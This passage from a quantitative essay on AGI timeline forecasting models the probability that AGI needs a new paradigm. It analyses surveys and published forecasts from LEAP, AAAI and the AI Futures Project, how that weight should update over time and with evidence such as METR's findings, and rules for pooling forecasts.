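which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. To reach 50%, G has to reach 62.5%, halfway between the conditional median and the 75th percentile. Spreading the probability evenly between those two dates puts the unconditional median in about 2057. The 90th percentile is later than 2100, if there is one. The article doesn't divide the remaining 20% between late dates and "never".

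The figure of 2057 combines medians of separate answers, so it may not match any expert's view. In a panel of three, one expert might give 95% with a conditional median of 2050, another 80% with 2040, and the third 30% with 2080. The panel's medians would be 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. The experts' unconditional medians would be just after 2050, in the 2040s, and not before 2100, so the middle one would be just after 2050. If the conditional medians were instead 2040, 2080 and 2050, in the same order, the panel's medians would stay the same, but the middle unconditional median would come after 2080. Only the individual answers could show whether 2057 is close to LEAP's middle unconditional median.

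The question also depends on when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, which could be before it does, well after, or never. A laboratory might build such a system and never sell it, in which case AGI would have arrived in the running example but not by LEAP's definition. The panel might also split over whether "every" occupation literally meant every one. The 20% includes these two cases as well as a missing insight, a catastrophe or a ban.

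An earlier LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, had a related problem. The report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that a forecast of how votes will divide is not the probability of an event, and the LEAP team changed the wording of its report. The AGI question in Wave 8 does ask for a probability, so it faces only the weaker objection that the event being forecast is a verdict by the panel.

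The dates are probably outdated. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compares forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened and finds that experts underestimated progress and superforecasters were further off. His own LEAP forecast was that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. They had reached 94% by September.

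Wave 8 shows the same tendency. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks, with 80% success on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks in 2030. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Errors like these are a good reason to move the conditional dates earlier, but a weaker reason to change the 80%, since a panellist can underestimate the next two years of progress and still be right about the chance of a ban or a war. If every conditional date moved ten years earlier and the 80% stayed the same, the unconditional median would move from about 2057 to about 2047, and the chance of no agreement before 2100 would still be 20%.

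## What weights do published forecasts state or imply?

Forecasters rarely publish w, the probability they assign to AI needing a new paradigm. Most publish dates, and some say in interviews that something is still missing, so readers usually have to infer w.

### Weights in words

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave one of the few explicit figures. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (July 2025), he called it "kind of 50/50 whether new things are needed" for AGI or whether scaling existing methods would be enough. He said DeepMind was pushing both as hard as possible, with about half of its resources on new ideas.

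Taken literally, this puts w at 50%. But a loose "50/50" could mean anything from 40% to 60%, and the running example's median moves by 13 years across that range. Hassabis may also have meant only that he didn't know.

How to read Hassabis's 50% depends even more on what he counts as new. In January 2026, he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI (Fortune, 2026). He listed the gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Under Genewein and colleagues' distinction, continual learning and longer working memory are evolutions, not paradigm shifts. If these are the advances Hassabis had in mind, much of his 50% belongs in this report's branch C, and his weight on a paradigm shift could be far lower.

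His definition of AGI has the opposite effect, because it requires more than the RAND definition. He means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In the podcast, he doubted that the systems of 2025 could have made an advance like the transformer.

Genewein and colleagues give no probability for a paradigm shift. They think predicting one is "near impossible", but that this is no reason to dismiss the possibility. They also think a shift would probably come in response to the current paradigm hitting a ceiling. A forecaster who agrees should start the timeline for branch N when progress stalls instead of today.

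A much lower figure comes from Barnett's question on the prediction platform Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, where only an approach other than deep learning would count as a new paradigm. In October 2024, the community forecast from 267 people was 95% for deep learning, which leaves 5% for everything else. The average of their individual forecasts was 84.8%, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. A successor to the transformer would still be deep learning, and so would LeCun's proposed architecture, so someone could agree with the 95% and also think that AGI needs an idea as big as any since 2012. The forecast therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Perez's 2020 estimate of 75% for fundamental breakthroughs.

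The Metaculus question is also about the *first* AGI, so answers to it are conditional on AGI arriving. In the running example, with w at 30%, branch N accounts for 28% of the cases in which AGI arrives, because some of its probability is on "never". The difference is small here but would be large for someone who thinks the missing insight may not exist.

### A survey in which 76% were doubtful

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Universities were the main employer for 67%, and corporate research for 19%.

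The 76% is the share of people who think scaling is unlikely to be enough, not the probability that AGI needs a new paradigm. It doesn't tell us how unlikely they think it is. Suppose that "unlikely" means a probability below 50%, and that everyone else put it at 50% or more. The average probability that scaling is enough could then be as low as 12%, if the doubters all said 0% and the rest said 50%. It could also be almost 62%, if the doubters all said just under 50% and the rest said 100%. The average w is therefore between 38% and 88%.

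The share of doubters can also change much more than respondents' beliefs do. If every respondent's probability that current methods suffice rose from 45% to 55%, the share of doubters would fall from 100% to zero, while the average weight on needing a new paradigm would fall by only ten points.

The wording is a second problem, because a respondent who expects AGI to come from today's models plus continual learning could reasonably say that scaling alone is unlikely to work but still put a low weight on branch N. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the question further, from current AI approaches to language models. The survey also set no deadline, so it doesn't separate people who expect a new idea in five years from those who expect it in fifty.

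Another answer suggests what the doubters think is missing. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. A half-symbolic system would still count as a new paradigm by the test of frontier-scale work, but it could build on techniques that have existed since the 1950s. Someone with this view could therefore combine a high w with an early arrival of AGI in branch N.

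Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. AAAI warns that the respondents on embodied AI were self-selected. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, so the 76% is better evidence of what academics thought then than of what they think now.

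### Reading a weight from three dates

Many forecasters who never mention a weight publish a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. These dates contain some information about w. For a single lognormal curve with log standard deviation σ, measured in years from the date of the forecast,

90th percentile / median = median / 10th percentile = e^(1.28σ).

The three dates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. If the upper ratio is much larger than the lower one, the late side of the forecast is stretched, which a slow second branch would explain.

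The AI Futures Project published suitable forecasts on 16 August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead gave dates for the automated coder. The months in brackets count from publication.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Lower ratio | Upper ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 (5) | November 2027 (15) | April 2030 (44) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
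| Lifland | June 2027 (10) | January 2030 (41) | October 2070 (530) | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Halstead | January 2027 (5) | January 2029 (29) | January 2050 (281) | 5.8 | 9.7 |

Kokotajlo's dates fit a single lognormal almost perfectly, but Lifland's and Halstead's don't. A lognormal with Lifland's 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile in August 2040, and so, by coincidence, would one with Halstead's. Lifland's actual 90th percentile is thirty years later than that, and Halstead's is more than nine years later. Ord's forecast for transformative AI is lopsided in the same way. Measured in years from the forecast, its median is about 4 times its 10th percentile, and its 90th percentile is about 8 times its median.

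The running example shows how the test behaves when the weight is known:

| Weight w | Lower ratio | Upper ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 4.4 |

The upper ratio rises steeply at first, because a small weight on the slow branch moves the 90th percentile a long way and the median hardly at all. Once the weight passes one half, the median is in the slow branch too, and the lower ratio eventually becomes the larger one. This has happened by a weight of 80%, because the 20% left on the early branch lengthens the early tail. Looking only for a long late tail would therefore miss the forecasters who are most convinced that AGI needs a new idea.

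Other distributions can also make the ratios of the median to the 10th percentile and of the 90th percentile to the median misleading. Under Lindy's law both ratios are 9, so a forecast with a very heavy tail looks like a single lognormal. A constant hazard gives 6.6 and 3.3, which looks like a high weight although there is only one process. A weight of a few percent is hard to detect because most of it lies beyond the 90th percentile. Kokotajlo's dates are rounded to the month, and that rounding alone could hide a weight of about 4% on a branch in which the coder never arrives.

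His forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the one Ord discussed in March 2026, was more lopsided, with a lower ratio of about 4 and an upper ratio of more than 6. We would expect this difference if the broader milestone is more likely than the coder to need a new idea, though the two forecasts are some months apart.

### Seven weights for one forecast

Lifland's forecast has the longest tail of the three, so it is the natural one to fit. Let branch C be a lognormal with an unknown median and spread, and let w be unknown too. Lifland's three published dates are just enough to determine these three numbers once we assume a distribution for branch N. In every row of the next table, the fitted mixture matches all three dates.

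| Assumed branch N | Implied w | Implied median of branch C |
|---|---|---|
| The coder never arrives | 10% | 3.0 years |
| Running example, with 80 years in place of 40 | 12% | 2.9 years |
| Running example | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Constant hazard of 2% a year | 24% | 2.5 years |
| Four steps averaging 10 years each | 28% | 2.2 years |
| Lindy's law, a = 16 | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Lindy's law, a = 9 | 59% | 1.8 years |

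The implied weight on branch N ranges from 10% to 59%, depending on how long that branch is assumed to take. Lifland puts 10% on dates after October 2070, about 44 years away, and in these fits nearly all of that 10% comes from branch N. The weight is therefore roughly 10% divided by the chance that branch N has still not produced AGI after 44 years. If that chance is 100%, the weight is 10%. Under Lindy's law counted from the transformer, the chance is only 17%, so the weight is 59%.

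A fourth date wouldn't help much, because the fits in the top and bottom rows give similar chances that the coder will have arrived by August 2036, 79% and 72% respectively, so a forecaster who wanted readers to know her weight would have to state it.

The same reasoning can turn the probability of a late arrival into an upper limit on w. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post on its new model, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Even if all of that 6% came from branch N, his w could be at most about 8% with the running example's version of the branch. With Lindy's law, the limit is 15% if the years are counted from deep learning and 23% if they are counted from the transformer. The higher limits probably fit his views better, since he expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI research is automated.

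His comments in the post are consistent with a low weight on a long delay. He had been "very unimpressed" by arguments about the limits of the current paradigm, because researchers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He found two limits especially plausible, continual learning and the amount of data that models need. He wouldn't have been that surprised if models had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either. But he also thought it plausible that they would reach human level on both in only a few years, and he wasn't sure that automating AI research required this.

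### Tails that come from somewhere else

All seven fits assume that Lifland's tail consists of a missing insight. His own explanations suggest that much of it doesn't.

In December 2025, Lifland's version of the group's model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then adjusted these by hand to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and limitations in the model and the possibility that a data shortage would slow progress more than the model assumed. He had made a similar correction to the group's earlier model, which predicted a slightly stronger kind of coder in December 2028. He said 2030 instead, and by the end of 2025 he thought his own date looked better.

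Doubt of this kind stretches the tail of a forecast more than it shifts the median. The group acknowledges that the risk of reality departing dramatically from the model grows with the length of the extrapolation. Lifland's adjustment moved the median by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years.

Halstead's August 2026 forecast shows such a correction most clearly, because he published the probabilities before and after it. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. So about half of the 20% that he leaves for dates after January 2035 comes from his correction. His reasons included rough input data, unknown unknowns, and the chance that poor judgement or alignment would hold coding systems back even as their technical skill improved.

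The mathematics of distrust is the same as that of a missing insight. Let u be the probability that the model is wrong, F_M the model's forecast and F_W the forecast for the case where it is wrong. Then

F(t) = (1 − u)F_M(t) + uF_W(t).

Halstead's figures fit a one-in-seven chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case an AI coder has no chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. They fit equally well with a one-in-three chance that the model is moderately wrong, in which case those chances are 40% and 60%. The published dates don't show whether the error would come from a missing idea, a bug in the code or a shortage of data.

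Lifland's model had a long tail even before he adjusted it by hand, with a 90th percentile more than seven times as far away as its median. In an interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says one cause is that the inputs to progress will grow much more slowly if AGI doesn't come soon, because neither spending on chips nor the number of researchers can keep growing at recent rates.

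This effect can be large even when w is zero. Suppose the progress still needed is lognormal and, at today's pace, would take 1 year at the 10th percentile, 3 at the median and 9 at the 90th percentile. If the pace drops to a third after four years, the first two figures stay the same, but the 90th percentile rises to 19 years. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median rises from 3 to more than 6, while the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile stays at 3. Slower growth in computing power belongs to the dates of branch C, so a reader who attributed this longer tail to branch N would be wrong about what the forecaster believes.

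The forecast also varies with the model's parameters. A simple version of the group's August method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 10 months, it would arrive in early 2030.

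This calculation has no separate term for a missing insight. If the methods were reaching their limits, the only sign would be a doubling time that kept getting longer. A forecaster's uncertainty about growth rates may therefore include some of her doubt about the paradigm, and she might not recognise that doubt as a weight.

Each author's August forecast is a weighted mixture of three methods for estimating when the coder would arrive, based on uplift, company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident than the model. Their agreement is little evidence about w, because all three extrapolate trends that the current paradigm produced, and if that paradigm stopped improving, all three trends would probably fail together.

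Politics is one explanation that no longer applies, because the group's forecasts have excluded bans and deliberate pauses since August 2026. Before that, the group's supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed the opposite. Lifland's 90th percentile moved from 2085 to 2070 between December and August, and some of that change may reflect the exclusion of bans and pauses rather than news about AI.

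## How should the weight change as time passes and systems improve?

A forecaster who puts w at 20% in 2027 should have a different weight by 2037, even if her original reasoning was sound. Each year without AGI is evidence against the branch in which it was likely to arrive early. What AI systems learn to do in the meantime may also change her weight, her dates or both.

### Empty drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people judge their chances while they look for something that may not be there. Suppose a desk has eight drawers, and there is an 80% chance that a letter is in one of them, with every drawer equally likely. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary locked drawers for the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. All ten drawers are then equally likely to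 hold it. After n empty drawers, 10 − n are left and 8 − n of those are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is

(8 − n)/(10 − n).

The chance that the letter is in one of the unopened drawers falls from 80% to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Over the same search, the chance that the next drawer holds the letter rises from 10% to 17% to 33%. Falk and colleagues call this combination psychologically counterintuitive.

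For AGI, the years are the drawers in the desk and branch N is the pair of locked ones. If t years pass without AGI, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

w(t) = wS_N(t) / [(1 − w)S_C(t) + wS_N(t)].

The numerator is the probability that AGI needs a new insight and has not arrived by time t. The denominator is the probability that AGI has not arrived by then, whether or not it needs one.

In the running example, w starts at 20%, so branch C has the other 80%. Half of branch C's probability falls before January 2032, which leaves 40 percentage points, while branch N still has almost all of its 20. If AGI has not arrived by then, branch N accounts for about 20 of the remaining 60 points, and w is 33%. If AGI has still not arrived by January 2037, branch C has 10 points left and branch N has nearly 20, so w is 66%.

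| No AGI by January of | Weight w | Median | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | early 2033 | 6.0 |
| 2030 | 24% | early 2034 | 4.1 |
| 2032 | 33% | late 2036 | 4.8 |
| 2034 | 46% | late 2041 | 7.8 |
| 2037 | 66% | late 2054 | 17.8 |
| 2042 | 87% | mid-2068 | 26.6 |
| 2047 | 95% | late 2075 | 28.9 |

The size of the update depends on how unlikely a long wait was under each branch. If branch C has a log standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.6, a long delay is more likely under it, and w is only 46% in 2037. If branch N follows Lindy's law counted from the transformer, AGI was likely to arrive fairly soon under that branch too, so it loses probability along with branch C. In that case, w reaches 49% in 2037, and the median is mid-2042 instead of late 2054.

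### A median that outruns the calendar

Between January 2032 and January 2037, the forecaster's median moves 18 years later. She has applied one formula to one set of beliefs throughout and could have written out the whole table in 2027, though a critic who had kept her old forecasts would probably accuse her of making excuses.

At time t, the median m is the date at which the survival function has fallen to half its present value, so S(m) = S(t)/2. Differentiating both sides gives

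dm/dt = h(t)/h(m),

where h is the hazard rate of the mixture. The median recedes faster than the calendar whenever the hazard today is higher than the hazard at the median date. With a constant hazard the two are equal, and AGI stays the same number of years away for ever. In the running example the hazard is 18% a year in January 2032 and 10% at the median, so the median recedes by 1.8 years per year. Five years later the figures are 9.7% and 2.4%, and it recedes by about four.

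These delays reflect only one of the two outcomes the forecaster considered in 2027. She also gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive before 2032, in which case her median of 2033 would have been too late. Her probability of AGI by January 2037 starts at 71%. It rises to 100% if AGI arrives before 2032 and falls to 51% if it doesn't, and the average of these two, weighted by their chances, is still 71%. A critic who looks only at cases where AGI hasn't arrived sees just the downward revisions.

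A median that moves back a year for every year that passes is more suspicious. Someone who starts with the same branch C and sets w at exactly zero can never raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Her median is about three years away in 2030, in 2037 and in 2047. She had given a 1% chance to AGI not arriving by 2047, while the forecaster with w at 20% had given it 18%. Those probabilities are a fairer test of bias than the movement of the median.

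Medians can also move later for reasons that have little to do with the passage of time. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. Less than a year had passed since *AI 2027*, but the group had changed its model, in large part by assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. That kind of revision needs its own justification, and this one looked much worse eleven months later.

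### Why the yearly chance falls

Between January 2032 and January 2037, the chance that AGI arrives in the next twelve months stays at 24% in branch C and rises from 0.2% to 0.8% in branch N. The overall chance still falls, from 16% to 9%.

Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, write the hazard of a mixed population as

h(t) = π(t)h₁(t) + [1 − π(t)]h₂(t),

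where π(t) is the share of the survivors who belong to the first group. Members of the riskier group drop out sooner, so the survivors increasingly belong to the safer one. In their simplest case, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The hazard for the whole population begins at 0.05 and sinks towards 0.01. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as the years go by, for example, but this may only mean that some were always going to reoffend and did so early.

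In another of their cases, one group's hazard rises steadily and the other group is immune, so the overall hazard rises and later falls. They mention that divorce rates follow this pattern, which can happen even if no individual marriage becomes safer after its first few years. In a forecast that puts some probability on AGI never arriving, the "never" scenarios are the immune group.

Vaupel and Yashin were writing about populations, whose members drop out over time. AI has only one history, but a forecaster considers many possible ones, and each year without AGI rules out some of the ways current methods could have succeeded. Her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in a given year could therefore fall through the 2030s even if AI progressed as fast as ever, so she should not cite the fall as evidence that research has slowed.

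### Evidence in the form of odds

Waiting is a slow way to learn. Suppose the forecaster observes something about AI systems, E. The odds form of Bayes' rule is

w′/(1 − w′) = w/(1 − w) × P(E | N)/P(E | C),

where w′ is the new weight. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two branches predicted E. Waiting fits the same formula with a ratio of S_N(t)/S_C(t), which in the running example is 2 after five years and about 8 after ten.

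Take an observation that is three times as likely if current methods are enough. A forecaster with w at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 3, so her new weight is 25%. The same observation moves other forecasters by very different amounts:

| Weight before | Weight after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 6.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 25% | 13.3 years | 6.5 years |
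| 80% | 57% | 34.5 years | 19.3 years |

The median moves by about nine months in the first row, seven years in the second and fifteen in the third. So people who agree on what a result means can still revise their forecasts by very different amounts.

A forecaster who would lower w if E happened should also raise it if E fails to happen. Suppose she gave E a 60% chance in branch C and a 20% chance in branch N, a likelihood ratio of three. The chances of E failing to happen were then 40% and 80%, so if it does fail, she should raise w from 50% to 67%. Anyone who lowers w after each success but leaves it alone after each failure can drift towards branch C even when the results as a whole favour branch N.

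A forecaster can also easily apply the ratio twice to the same evidence. If a new model sets records on five coding benchmarks, the five results are probably one piece of evidence, because a forecaster who knew the first two scores could have guessed the rest.

### Faster, or enough?

Some evidence says little about whether current methods will reach AGI and a lot about when they will if they do. It should change the dates in branch C and leave w alone. In the running example with w at 20%, the two kinds of news affect different parts of the forecast:

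| | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Before | early 2033 | early 2071 |
| Branch C's median moves from 5 years to 3 | mid-2030 | early 2071 |
| w falls from 20% to 8% | spring 2032 | spring 2042 |

News about speed brings the median forward by more than two years and has no visible effect on the 90th percentile. News about sufficiency (whether current methods are enough) moves the median by months and the 90th percentile by 29 years. So a reader who compares a forecaster's median and 90th percentile before and after a revision can make a reasonable guess at what changed her mind, at least if her weight is low.

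The two kinds of news also interact. With branch C's median at 3 years, the forecaster expects AGI sooner, so its absence changes her weight more. If AGI has not arrived by January 2032, her weight rises to 56% instead of 33%.

A single forecast revision can combine a judgement about the speed of progress with one about how much progress is needed. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. This change concerns only speed. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. Here he changed his view of how capable AI must be, but still assumed that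 more of the same progress would get it there.

### The revision of November 2026

In November 2026 the same group made a much larger change. The biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with the research.

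The public part of the evidence is fairly thin. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The published estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

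If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

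Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that level before 2029. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

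Nearly all of this change concerns speed. The group's simple methods each take a quantity that has been rising and extend it:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

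Lifland and colleagues also reran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median forecast from those histories was February 2027. This is a proper Bayesian update, but only over the futures the model contains. If none of them includes progress stopping for lack of a new idea, measuring the speed of progress can't change the probability of that outcome in the model.

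The new dates limit how high w can be. If a missing insight would be very unlikely to arrive and produce a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, anyone who sees more than a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by then must have w below about 50% for it. But Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gave a 50% chance before 2029, already implied nearly the same limit, so he could have moved his forecast to 2027 without changing w.

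METR's findings still provide some evidence about whether current methods are sufficient. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR would more probably have seen such limits if current methods were close to their ceiling. The size of METR's surprise is a poor measure of how much w should change, because an observation can be very unlikely in both branches. If the speed-up had a 4% chance in branch C and a 2% chance in branch N, the likelihood ratio would be only two, and a weight of 20% would fall to 11%. The acceleration should also make the forecast dates in branch N earlier.

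With dates this early, waiting will soon be informative. Someone with w at 20% might give a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, all of it from branch C. If 2028 begins without one, 20 points remain in branch C and 20 in branch N, so her w has risen to 50% in a single year. She could reply that her range of dates in branch C was too narrow, which is reasonable to suspect of a forecast based on a few months of unusual data, but the reply would be more convincing if she had widened the range beforehand.

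### Which forecasts were too slow?

Todd's October 2026 review covers a longer record, and most of the forecasting errors it describes are about speed. He forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

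He explains his own errors in similar terms. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake involves a view about new paradigms.

Mathematics is the exception, because AI seems to have progressed faster there than forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving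 hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap is one reason people think current methods are missing something, so its apparent disappearance in mathematics should lower w for anyone whose doubts depended on it. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment or the wider economy by now.

### The sceptics' reply

People can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines. In a survey by the forecasting site AI Digest, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI also names doubt about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AGI is close. For someone with Erdil's view, a high score is about as likely in branch N as in branch C, so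 the likelihood ratio is close to one.

One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. That signal is easy to provide when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but not when nobody will know for months whether a decision was good. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI's own study of the recent acceleration, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

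METR tried some tasks of this kind in November, in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to measure is part of a researcher's job, so the first failure is directly relevant to the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027.

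This should raise w somewhat, but by less than the sceptics might want. In branch C, systems that will eventually succeed would also be bad at judgement for a while, particularly if developers have trained them mainly on things a computer can check. If the failures were 90% likely in branch N and 60% likely in branch C, they would raise w from 20% to 27%. Evidence that judgement had stopped improving over several generations of models would be much stronger, but two results from one month cannot provide it.

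In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that, at 80% reliability, extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observes. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if task lengths double every four months, as they did in METR's original plot, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. That lag would delay branch C by less than two years and leave w unchanged.

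That calculation assumes that performance on real work improves at the same rate as benchmark scores, and Naam says it doesn't. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle in practice grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and slower growth could still reach the same level eventually. But if the gap keeps widening while benchmark scores climb, the delay will have no fixed length, and the case that AI is missing an idea will be considerably stronger.

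## What do different rules for combining forecasts do to the two branches?

Two people can read METR's results the same way and still end up with weights of 10% and 80%. Getting a single forecast from such people requires combining their curves, and common rules for doing so can give medians nine years apart when applied to the same three forecasts.

For decades, statisticians have proposed rules for combining forecasts. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the many proposals made by then and includes an annotated bibliography. Four rules are enough to show what can happen to a forecast with two branches.

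### Four rules

Suppose n forecasters have cumulative probabilities F₁(t) to Fₙ(t). The **linear pool** averages the probabilities at each date:

F_L(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n.

If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and another gives 40%, the linear pool gives 60%.

**Quantile averaging** averages dates instead. Let Qᵢ(p) be the earliest date by which forecaster i gives AGI a probability of at least p, which is how Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, define a quantile. The combined date for each percentile is then

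Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)]/n.

Yu, Taylor and Meng explain in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that the linear pool averages the cumulative curves vertically on a chart, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

The **median of medians** is the middle of the forecasters' median dates. Taking the middle date at each percentile gives a whole curve. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the middle probability at each date instead, and shows that under certain conditions this is equivalent to taking the middle date at each percentile. With an odd number of forecasters and continuous curves, both methods give the same result.

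The **geometric mean of odds** first turns each probability into odds, Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t)/[1 − Fᵢ(t)]. It then multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

O(t) = [O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), F_G(t) = O(t)/[1 + O(t)].

An 80% chance is odds of 4 and a 40% chance is odds of 0.67. Their geometric mean is 1.63, or 62%.

### Same branches, different weights

Suppose three forecasters accept the two branches of the running example and disagree only about w. Two optimists put it at 10% and 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 80%. Their median dates for AGI are mid-2032, early 2033 and mid-2061.

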